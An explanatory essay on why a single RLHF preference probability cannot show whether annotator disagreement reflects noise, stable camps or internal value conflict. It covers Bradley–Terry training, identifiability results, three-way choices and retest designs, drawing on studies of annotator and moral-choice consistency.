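# What a single preference probability hides about value conflicts, and which labels recover it

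## How many judgments become one number, and what 0.6 can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write down as a rule. Nobody has a formula for a tactful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which is more tactful. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator, who is usually paid, judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The preference probability is the share of these judgments that favour response A over response B. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, it is 0.6.

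A preference probability gives the size of the majority but no other information about the annotators. If the probability is 0.6, everyone might lean slightly towards A, or sixty people in a hundred might be sure of A and the other forty just as sure of B. Or most annotators might be torn, each finding A better in one respect and B better in another. Training on the number alone has the same effect in all three cases.

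### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF took something like its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human choices. Annotators watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the three-stage recipe that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as canonical.

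Developers start with a language model that only continues text and train it on example questions and answers until it reliably answers what people ask. Next they collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

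The form that annotators fill in limits what they can record. In a forced choice, they must pick A or B and cannot answer "tied" or "cannot say". Lambert describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. The eight-point scale does record how strongly someone prefers a response, but its users discarded that information before training and kept only which response was preferred.

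When several annotators judge the same pair, developers commonly take the majority vote, as *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out, so a 60–40 split becomes a plain "A". Using every vote as a separate training example preserves the 0.6. Many datasets, however, hold only one judgment per pair. The InstructGPT team employed about 40 contractors but, to save money, collected only one label for most comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also usually collected one label per comparison. A reward model trained on such data is fitted to thousands of similar pairs with one verdict each, and the 0.6 exists only in the model's predictions, as a compromise among those verdicts.

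Annotators in both projects agreed with one another a little over 72% of the time. If every pair of responses had split the annotators in the same proportion, that split would be roughly 84 to 16. A 60–40 pair is therefore more contested than a typical one, but not very unusual.

Either kind of pooling leaves out who made each judgment and why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affected a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as who judged, the criterion they applied, or a lapse of attention. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its users' votes. Most users vote down information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, because their families are well off, but the data don't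 record family income. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Leading AI companies still use preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the material for reinforcement learning. AI systems now make some of the judgments that people used to make, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. The companies do not publish what share of the judgments comes from AI.

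### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from votes to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a preference probability. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

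Training works backwards from the votes. Write p for the share of votes that went to A, d for the score gap a − b, and σ(d) for the probability 1 / (1 + e^−d) that the formula assigns to A. The training procedure looks for the gap that minimises the loss

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(d) = p, that is, where the predicted probability equals the observed share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on a family of models that generate images, gives the same account in words: training adjusts the reward model's win probabilities until they align with the human win rates. Solving for the gap gives

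d = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and for p = 0.6 this is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In chess terms that is a lead of some 70 Elo points. An even division gives a gap of 0, and a 90–10 division gives about 2.2.

The loss depends on the votes only through p, so any two groups of annotators with the same vote share produce the same loss curve and the same ideal gap, whatever their reasons for voting as they did. A real reward model is a single network that scores every response to every prompt, so no pair sits exactly at its own ideal gap, but these votes push the gap towards 0.41. Majority voting pushes the gap higher because it sets p to 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows.

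The last stage of training can turn a narrow lead among annotators, such as a score gap of 0.41, into a nearly fixed choice by the model. The InstructGPT objective rewards a high score and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum of an objective like this, the odds of giving A instead of B are multiplied by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). A system that started at even odds would give A 60% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58 and the system would give A about 98% of the time. Actual training only approaches this optimum.

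### Sixty votes for the blunt reply

Suppose someone tells an AI system that they have put their savings into a new business, shares the plan and asks for an opinion. The plan is weak. Response A says bluntly that the costs exceed any plausible sales and that the person should stop spending now. Response B gently praises the work, says that every new business is hard, and suggests another look at the costs. Lambert illustrates the effect of RLHF on style with a similar contrast between a brisk and a sympathetic reply to someone panicking about a presentation. The business plan is a harder case because the gentle reply plays down something the person badly needs to know.

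One hundred annotators each make one forced choice between the two replies, and 60 choose A. At least three populations would yield that count.

| Population | Who is in it | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 100 people who would each pick A on 60% of occasions | 60 on average | 40 on average |
| Split population | 60 people who always pick A and 40 who always pick B | 60 | 40 |
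| Internal conflict | 20 people who pick A outright and 80 who find A more honest and B kinder, cannot rank them, and divide evenly when forced | 20 + 40 | 40 |

In a mild consensus, every annotator leans slightly towards the blunt reply but might choose the gentle one on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 58.6% where they had first called one response only "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect from weak preferences. A weak preference can still be real. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) criticises how developers read these data, but accepts that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a measurable lean and that training on it can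 be defensible.

In the split population, all one hundred people would give the same answer next week. Sixty think that someone about to lose their savings must hear the truth without softening, and forty think that a harsh verdict will only make the person stop listening. Zhang and colleagues looked at the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. After reading samples, they concluded that most of these cases came from vague prompts or differences of taste over things like length or technical depth, not from annotators' mistakes. This makes real camps plausible, but it doesn't show that they are stable, because the study did not test whether each annotator would repeat the same vote.

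Open-ended answers give better evidence of opposed wishes than forced choices do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 such answers from 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Some respondents wanted it to act like a human, and others explicitly did not. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views aired. So the sixty people who vote for the blunt reply because they value honesty may not all mean the same thing by honesty.

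With internal conflict, the disagreement is within individual people. Suppose twenty of a hundred annotators simply prefer A. The other eighty see that A is more honest and B is kinder, care about both, and have no settled way to weigh them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an extreme case in which a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand people or the respondent's own mother, so the respondent has strong reasons on both sides. They distinguish this from indifference, where a person has no reason to favour either option, as when the trolley can spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice doesn't let people report either state. They argue that at best it erases the conflict, and at worst it prompts the person to answer arbitrarily.

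The even split among the eighty is an assumption. People might resolve the tension by habit, and if all eighty defaulted to honesty, A would get every vote. An employer can also tell annotators which value to put first. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Votes cast under such an instruction may reflect the instruction more than the annotator's own priorities.

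The rules for recording answers matter just as much. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the judgment from the data. If the eighty torn annotators had chosen "equally good", the share for A, the blunt reply, would again be 60 out of 100. If they had chosen "unable to compare", only the twenty outright votes would remain, and the hundred annotators would appear unanimous for A.

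Some of the sixty votes may express no view. Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question at different times. They expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better, but they worry about value-laden judgments, which the business plan calls for. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. In the business-plan example, eighty bored annotators who choose at random would on average divide 40 to 40, just as eighty conscientious but conflicted ones do. Real groups presumably contain some of each, along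 with people who firmly prefer one response and people who lean slightly toward one.

The system should behave differently for each of these populations. In one case, the 40 dissenting votes are mostly noise that more data would average out. In another, they come from people who want to hear something else, or from people who would have liked an answer that was both honest and kind. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) name three possible responses to disagreement: denoise the votes, personalise the system, or query further before acting. They also prove that anonymous forced choices cannot reveal which of these the situation requires.

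## Why pooled A-or-B labels cannot tell the cases apart

To prove that anonymous forced choices hide the reasons for disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues model how annotators would answer if they weren't forced to choose. The model considers one prompt and one pair of responses. Each annotator has a stable type, which includes any lasting trait that affects their judgment, such as their values or how they read the instructions. The type sets the probability of each of three answers: A is better, B is better, or no preference. "No preference" includes ties, refusals and cases where the annotator can't compare the two responses.

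For an annotator of a given type, write a for the chance of having no preference, and m for the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. Someone who always prefers A has m = 1, someone who always prefers B has m = −1, and someone who never has a preference has a = 1 and m = 0. The three chances must add up to one, so m can't be further from zero than 1 − a. Three numbers then describe the population:

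- the average direction μ, which is the mean of m across annotators
- persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m between annotators
- the no-preference share α, which is the mean of a

When annotators must choose A or B, those with no preference pick either with equal probability. Their votes cancel out on average, so the probability of a vote for A is (1 + μ)/2. In the business-plan example, the preference probability is 0.6, so μ is 0.2.

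τ measures persistent disagreement, which is easy to confuse with the total spread of the votes. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the variance of a single vote is 1 − μ², which is 0.96 for every population that votes 60–40. Persistent disagreement is the part of this variance that comes from lasting differences between people. The rest comes from people who waver or choose at random.

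### What a 60–40 vote leaves open

With enough votes, anonymous forced choices determine μ exactly. According to the theorem, they are also compatible with every non-negative α and τ that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For μ = 0.2, the no-preference share can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and persistent disagreement anything from 0 to 0.96 − α.

The first half of the proof shows that no population can lie outside these limits. Every annotator satisfies |m| ≤ 1 − a, and averaging over annotators gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α, which is the first limit. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance of m is this average minus μ², which gives the second limit.

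The second half constructs a population for every point inside the limits. For any fixed μ and α, τ is zero if all annotators are identical, each with average lean μ and no preference on a share α of occasions. τ reaches its upper limit if a share α of the people never have a preference and each of the others always picks the same side. Mixing these two populations produces every value in between. For example, a population could combine 100 identical people, who each prefer A on 45% of occasions, prefer B on 25% and have no preference on 30%, with 45 people who always prefer A, 25 who always prefer B and 30 who never have a preference. These 200 people have α = 0.3 and τ = 0.33, and they still vote 60–40.

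The populations from the business-plan example fall at the edges of the permitted region:

| Population | τ | α | Source of the 0.96 variance in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 0 | 0 | People who would answer differently on another day |
| Split population | 0.96 | 0 | Lasting differences between the two camps |
| Internal conflict | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.80 from the coin tosses of the torn annotators, 0.16 from the lasting difference between them and the twenty who prefer A |

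Persistent disagreement is nonzero under internal conflict because twenty people reliably prefer the blunt reply and eighty reliably have no preference. A hundred identical people, each torn on 80% of occasions and preferring the blunt reply on the rest, would instead give α = 0.8 and τ = 0. This population and the three in the table mark the four corners of the region. Real groups of annotators probably lie inside it.

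Even if we knew τ and α exactly, we might not know why τ was high. It may reflect a difference in values, but it may also mean that two groups of annotators consistently interpreted the instructions differently.

### Why more votes do not help

With a million anonymous votes, a developer would know the preference probability to within about 0.001 but would learn nothing about τ or α, because two populations with the same μ produce the same distribution of votes at every sample size.

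Suppose a test uses the votes to label a population "split" or "mild consensus". If it labels 70% of split populations "split", it also labels 70% of mild-consensus populations "split". It is therefore wrong for 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. The two error rates of any such test add up to 100%, so the worse one is at least 50%, which a coin toss would match. The same argument applies to choosing between denoising the votes, personalising the system and querying further. Saravanan and colleagues simulated this choice with 512 forced choices per question and matching vote shares in all three situations. A rule that used only the votes picked the right action about as often as chance.

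Adding more prompts doesn't help either if the votes stay anonymous and the analyst assumes nothing about how a person's answers to different prompts relate. With such assumptions, an analyst can sometimes learn more, and the best-known attempts use mixture models, discussed below.

### When undecided people guess in one direction

Undecided people may lean towards the more honest reply or the first one on the screen, instead of choosing as if by a fair coin. We write c for this bias, which runs from −1 if they always pick B to 1 if they always pick A. The average vote is then μ + cα instead of μ.

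If the developer doesn't know c, they can no longer tell from a 60–40 vote even which reply people prefer on average. Given this formula and the limits on α, μ could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. At −0.4, forty people prefer the gentle reply and nobody prefers the blunt reply, but all sixty undecided people vote for the blunt one. At 0.6, sixty people prefer the blunt reply and all forty undecided people vote for the gentle one.

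These are extreme cases. If half the annotators had no preference and picked the blunt reply 60% of the time, μ would fall only from 0.2 to 0.1. Showing the replies in random order would remove a bias towards the first one, but not a habit of choosing the more honest reply when in doubt.

### Strength of preference

Votes also leave out how much each person cares. Suppose the sixty people who prefer the blunt reply find it better by 1 point on some scale of benefit, and the forty who prefer the gentle reply find it better by 5. On average, the gentle reply is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. If the margins are swapped, the votes stay the same, but the blunt reply is better by 2.6 points on average.

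Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, any learning algorithm that always returns the same scores for the same data will, for some population, rank responses differently from average utility, meaning the average benefit to the population's members. Their Pell Grant example is one such case, since a few students had far more at stake than the rest. Standard training instead ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often a response beats the others on average.

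They also prove that standard training does rank responses by average utility in some cases. Each person's valuation of a response differs from the average valuation by some amount. Under a mild technical condition, the ranking is correct if these differences are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Random lapses of attention might meet these conditions. The business-plan example doesn't, because someone who cares more than most people about honesty will tend to rate the blunt reply above its average and the gentle reply below its average.

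Under the Bradley–Terry model, one person's repeated answers carry information about how strongly they prefer one reply to another, because they switch often when the score gap is small and rarely when it is large. Pooling answers across people loses this information, since a 60–40 vote may reflect wavering or a difference between people. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the ranking by average reward. Their proof covers any population with at least two types of people whose choice probabilities change continuously with the score gap, so it applies to the Bradley–Terry model.

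The paper then considers a more modest goal: estimating how much the score gap between two responses varies from person to person. This variance is closely related to τ, which measures variation in people's choices instead of their scores. Without information about the annotators, M-estimators fail here too, because none reliably approaches the right variance as the data grow. M-estimators are the large family of methods that choose parameters by minimising an average loss over the data, and they include the usual ways of training a reward model. Linking pairs of judgments by the same person makes reliable estimation possible.

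### Could a better statistical model find the groups?

A statistician might object that these theorems assume too little, because people's values may shape their answers in regular ways. Someone who wants a blunt verdict on a business plan, for example, probably also wants one on a first novel. If so, it might be possible to identify the groups by fitting a model with the right structure to the whole dataset, even if the votes are anonymous.

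*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes pairwise data as the probability, for each prompt and each pair of responses that annotators compared, that one response beats the other. When a prompt has three or more responses, these probabilities can contradict any single set of scores. Odds multiply under a Bradley–Terry model, so if A beats B with odds of 1.5 and B beats C with odds of 1.5, A should beat C with odds of 2.25, or about 69% of the time. If A beats C only half the time, no single set of scores fits. Training then finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities that are closest overall to the observed ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

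A bad fit like this may mean that there are several groups with different scores, or that everyone is alike but nobody follows the Bradley–Terry formula. A good fit doesn't prove agreement either. Pukdee and colleagues show that developers can guarantee a good fit by building the dataset from winning responses drawn from one source and losing responses drawn independently from another.

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of several groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. The analyst tries to infer each group's scores and size from the pooled probabilities. Statisticians call the mixture identifiable if only one set of scores and sizes fits those probabilities exactly, apart from swapping the groups' names.

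Pooled labels on a single pair of responses cannot determine what each group prefers, because they give only one observed probability and, with two groups, there are three unknowns: the score gap in each group and the size of the first group. If annotators compare n responses in every possible pairing, there are n(n − 1)/2 probabilities and 2n − 1 unknowns. Four responses give six probabilities for seven unknowns, so the probabilities first outnumber the unknowns at five responses, with ten for nine.

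Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and whether two Bradley–Terry groups are identifiable from pairs was long an open question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with five or more responses they almost always are. They rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used algebra software to check that one numerical example has a unique solution. They then used a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the result to all possible scores and group sizes except a set with zero volume, which means that scores and group sizes picked at random have zero probability of being an exception.

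So the objection is partly right, and anonymous pairs can reveal groups if the assumptions hold. The assumptions are demanding, though:

- There are exactly two groups. The paper leaves larger numbers open.
- Everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for their group.
- The mix of the two groups is the same in every comparison.
- The analyst knows the exact probabilities, as if from infinitely many votes. The paper doesn't establish how many real votes would be enough.

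Many preference datasets also lack the necessary comparisons. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used in their experiments, has only two final responses for each conversation. An analyst would have to connect different prompts through shared features such as honesty or length, which requires further assumptions. Many earlier methods for mixtures avoid this problem by using richer data, such as complete rankings or several comparisons known to come from the same person or group.

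Even a perfect mixture model could not determine the no-preference share. For example, one person might always have a preference and prefer the blunt reply 60% of the time, while another is torn 80% of the time and prefers the blunt reply the other 20%. Both have m = 0.2, and if the second person tosses a fair coin when torn, both vote for the blunt reply 60% of the time. A model of forced choices can sort people only by how they vote, so it would put these two in the same group.

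### Mirror-image camps

The exceptions to the identifiability result include a case that matters for value conflicts. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider annotators who score a response by adding up its features, such as honesty and kindness, each multiplied by a personal weight. Half the population has one set of weights, and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If the first half sees a score gap of d between two responses, the second half sees −d. The pooled probability is

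½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½,

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). Every comparison comes out 50–50, however large the weights are. Two camps with fierce opposite views therefore produce the same data as two camps with mild opposite views, or as a population that is indifferent to everything. No number of prompts separates them.

The business-plan vote can be built in the same way. Suppose twenty people always prefer the blunt reply, and the other eighty form two camps of forty, each sure of its choice, with opposite preferences on every pair of replies. The vote is 60–40, as it would be if the eighty were torn and chose by coin toss. The two versions also produce the same split on every other pair of replies, provided the twenty vote the same way in both.

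Zhang and colleagues call the exceptions to their mixture result pathological, and equal camps with exactly opposite priorities must be rare. But a value conflict could plausibly produce two camps of similar size with nearly opposite priorities. Their pooled votes would be close to 50–50 on every pair, and telling them apart from indifferent people could take an enormous number of votes.

Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses removes this ambiguity. If we add a moderate reply C, halfway between the blunt and gentle ones, one camp might score the blunt, moderate and gentle replies 2, 0 and −2, while the other reverses those scores. In pairs, every reply still beats every other half the time. But when people choose among all three, the three-way Bradley–Terry formula gives the moderate reply a share of 1/(e² + 1 + e⁻²), or about 12%, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.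 The three-way choice is more informative because it shows that the same person preferred one response to two others, whereas anonymous pairs don't link one person's judgments.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from econometrics showing that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights in the population, even if each person answers only once. The theorem assumes that the responses vary enough in every feature, that the responses a person sees are unrelated to that person's values, that extreme weights are not too common, and that choices follow this formula. Someone torn between honesty and kindness might violate the last assumption by picking the moderate reply as a compromise far more often than the formula predicts, and an analyst would then misread the result.

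Learning from choices among three options instead of pairs gave a modest gain in a test on simulated annotators. Each annotator had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave one answer. An algorithm that searches for groups of annotators and trains a model for each group reached 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy on the two opposed personalities when it learned from pairs, and 58.4% on both when it learned from choices among three. On the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained using each annotator's true personality reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposed personalities, although they also had more data.

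Pairwise labels can be enough to tell the cases apart if each person judges many pairs and the dataset records which judgments came from the same person. In the same linear model, Chidambaram and colleagues show that a sufficiently varied set of comparisons determines one person's weights. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of weights, and they expect it to be very large for a realistic reward model.

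## Asking the same person again

A simpler way to look for lasting differences between people is to show some annotators the same comparison twice. In the business-plan example, the developer would collect the hundred votes, then ask some of the same annotators to choose between the blunt and gentle replies again two weeks later. The comparison would appear among new ones, with the replies in the opposite order and the earlier answer hidden. The dataset has to record that both votes came from the same person, but it doesn't need to identify that person.

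Reversing the order of the replies the second time avoids mistaking a habit of picking the left one for a firm view. People with this habit would choose the same reply both times if the order stayed the same, but they contradict themselves when it is reversed.

### How two answers reveal τ

As before, m is a person's average vote (+1 for A, −1 for B), and μ and τ are its mean and variance across people. Suppose someone's second answer depends on their lasting views but not on what they happened to answer the first time. The expected product of their two votes is then m × m, or m². The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so across the population

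Cov(first vote, second vote) = mean of m² − μ² = τ.

The last step is the definition of variance. The formula still holds when people with no preference answer by tossing a coin each time they are asked.

Saravanan and colleagues, who prove this formula, also express it in terms of how often votes disagree. The product of two votes is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the chance that they differ is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for votes from two different people and μ² + τ for two votes from one person. This gives

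- disagreement between two people = (1 − μ²)/2
- disagreement of one person with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves τ/2. If annotators contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, τ is zero and the population has no lasting differences on this question.

With a 60–40 vote, two annotators picked at random disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the population behind the vote. How often people disagree with themselves depends on the population:

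| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Gap | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 48% | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| Split population | 48% | 0% | 48 points | 0.96 |
| Internal conflict | 48% | 40% | 8 points | 0.16 |

Under internal conflict, the twenty people who prefer the blunt reply never switch and the eighty torn people switch half the time, so the overall switch rate is 40%.

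### Choosing who gets a kidney

Real people fall somewhere between these cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In a small study, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, number of children, how much they used to drink, and criminal record. In a larger study, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

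Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once in the small study and twice in the larger one. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They intended three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. Each session also contained two attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by getting the kidney.

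The researchers recruited 30 people for the small study and 82 for the larger one. They analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 and 52 people respectively. They measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. The minimum is 50%, when someone chooses each patient equally often.

On the easy choices, more than 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was about 99%. On the three controversial choices in the larger study, average stability was between 86% and 88%. Only one of the supposedly controversial choices in the small study divided people much, at 59–41, and stability there was about 90%. On each controversial choice in the larger study, some participants always gave the same answer, while others split their answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants never changed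 their answer on any of the six repeated choices.

One of these choices makes a good comparison with the business-plan vote. Patient A would gain 25 years of life and has two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and has one, but has waited two years longer and would be able to work more. A received 63.2% of the choices. Average stability was 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points across participants. Boerstler and colleagues did not calculate τ, but these published figures are enough for a rough estimate:

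- The average vote is μ = 2 × 0.632 − 1 = 0.264, so the variance of a single vote is 1 − 0.264² = 0.930.
- A person with stability s has an average vote of 2s − 1 in one direction or the other. The size of m therefore averages 0.716, with a standard deviation of 0.282.
- The mean of m² is 0.716² + 0.282² = 0.592.
- Persistent disagreement is τ = 0.592 − 0.264² = 0.522, which is 56% of 0.930.

On these figures, slightly more than half of the variation in votes comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from people changing their answers, so the group is somewhere between a mild consensus and a clean split. Two different participants would disagree about 47% of the time, and one participant asked twice would give different answers about 20% of the time.

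The estimate is rough for several reasons. Measured stability exaggerates how firm people are, because even someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would, on average, give their more frequent answer 59% of the time. Participants saw this choice roughly 10 to 20 times each, and correcting for the exaggeration lowers the estimate to between 51% and 54%. The 63.2% figure also gives more weight to people who completed more sessions, whereas the stability figures weight everyone equally. With 52 people, sampling error could move the result by about ten points in either direction. Since the same choice came up twice in each session, some participants may also have remembered their earlier answer, which would make τ look too large.

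### What makes people switch

Participants do not seem to have switched answers because they were rushing, a possibility Boerstler and colleagues considered. In the controversial cases of the larger study, people took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer, and 9 to 10 seconds when they stuck to it.

Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. People's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, and the rank correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.54. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn people's values, because close calls are also the most informative about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

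A larger follow-up supports the link between instability and difficulty. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed between three and five sessions of kidney choices. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. Each patient had eight features. In the easiest repeated choices, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. All eight features differed in both kinds of choice, but people's answers were much less stable when the features were split evenly.

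People with an internal conflict might behave that way, but so would someone who can weigh all the features and finds the totals nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who is indifferent between two patients might choose either one on different days and still follow a consistent policy.

People may also change their minds for good. Some follow-up participants relied more and more on the few features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or may have been working out what they believed. In the second case, a developer should trust the later answers more. Another 153 participants were inconsistent on the repeated choices and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on these people's own choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher than models of the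 most stable participants did. The researchers conclude that a record of choices, even over several sessions, doesn't show why someone changed.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

Annotation projects rarely check whether annotators give the same answer when asked again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

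They then ran their own test with 50 texts from each of four existing datasets, all texts the original annotators had disagreed on. Sixteen people labelled all of them twice, two weeks apart. On average, a person gave the same label again 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time.

The task of deciding whether a text is offensive had only two possible answers, so the formula for τ applies. Self-agreement was 74.4% and agreement between people was 68.3%. The gap of 6.1 points implies an average τ of about 0.12, which is roughly a fifth of the variation in labels, compared with about half in the kidney example. Most of the disagreement over these texts therefore seems to come from people who would answer differently another day, although the sample is small and the texts were probably borderline. Training a separate model for each annotator on such labels would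 mostly fit noise.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use these two measures to identify the causes of disagreement. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the question is presumably subjective. If they disagree with both, it is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. To check this, two researchers labelled each text subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On two of the four tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only a little more than chance, and their labels did not predict the agreement scores. The measures may still separate stable disagreement from unstable disagreement, but the experiment does not support using them to tell subjective questions from ambiguous ones.

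Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work after intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert had invented the labels, yet agreement between repeated labellings was only 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The segment boundaries were more stable, with scores of 0.47 to 0.73. This is one reader on an unusual task, but it shows that someone can fully understand the categories and still apply them inconsistently.

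Other judgments change less when people repeat them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, separately for form, meaning and overall. When they saw some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different annotators' ratings of meaning correlated at only about 0.45, which suggests that the differences between people were fairly stable.

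The evidence is thinner for preferences between AI responses. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better". That is still a lot of switching for a strong preference. The researchers responded by building their reward model only on the strong preferences. Their data can't show how much of the disagreement is persistent, because the formula needs two numbers and the retest gives only one. Participants judged responses to their own questions, and nobody else judged the same pairs.

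### No opinion, or too many

Political scientists have argued about unstable answers since the 1960s. Philip Converse, whose idea of non-attitudes came up earlier, considered an extreme case where some people have a real opinion and never change it, while everyone else answers at random. Researchers can test this by interviewing the same people three times. If it holds, anyone who changes sides between the first two interviews is guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third.

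Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, describe this as a limiting case, which Converse himself did not take as a full account of public opinion. They contrast it with Christopher Achen's 1975 argument that most people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions produce the unstable answers. They argue instead that people often hold several conflicting considerations and answer according to whichever one comes to mind.

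They tested this with a telephone survey of 457 Americans in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again about a month later. It covered government services, aid to Black Americans, and whether the government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living. Half the respondents said what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half explained their answers afterwards. Nearly everyone had something relevant to say. Among those who spoke before answering, about 40% gave reasons on both sides of an issue within a single interview, and about two-thirds did so over the two interviews.

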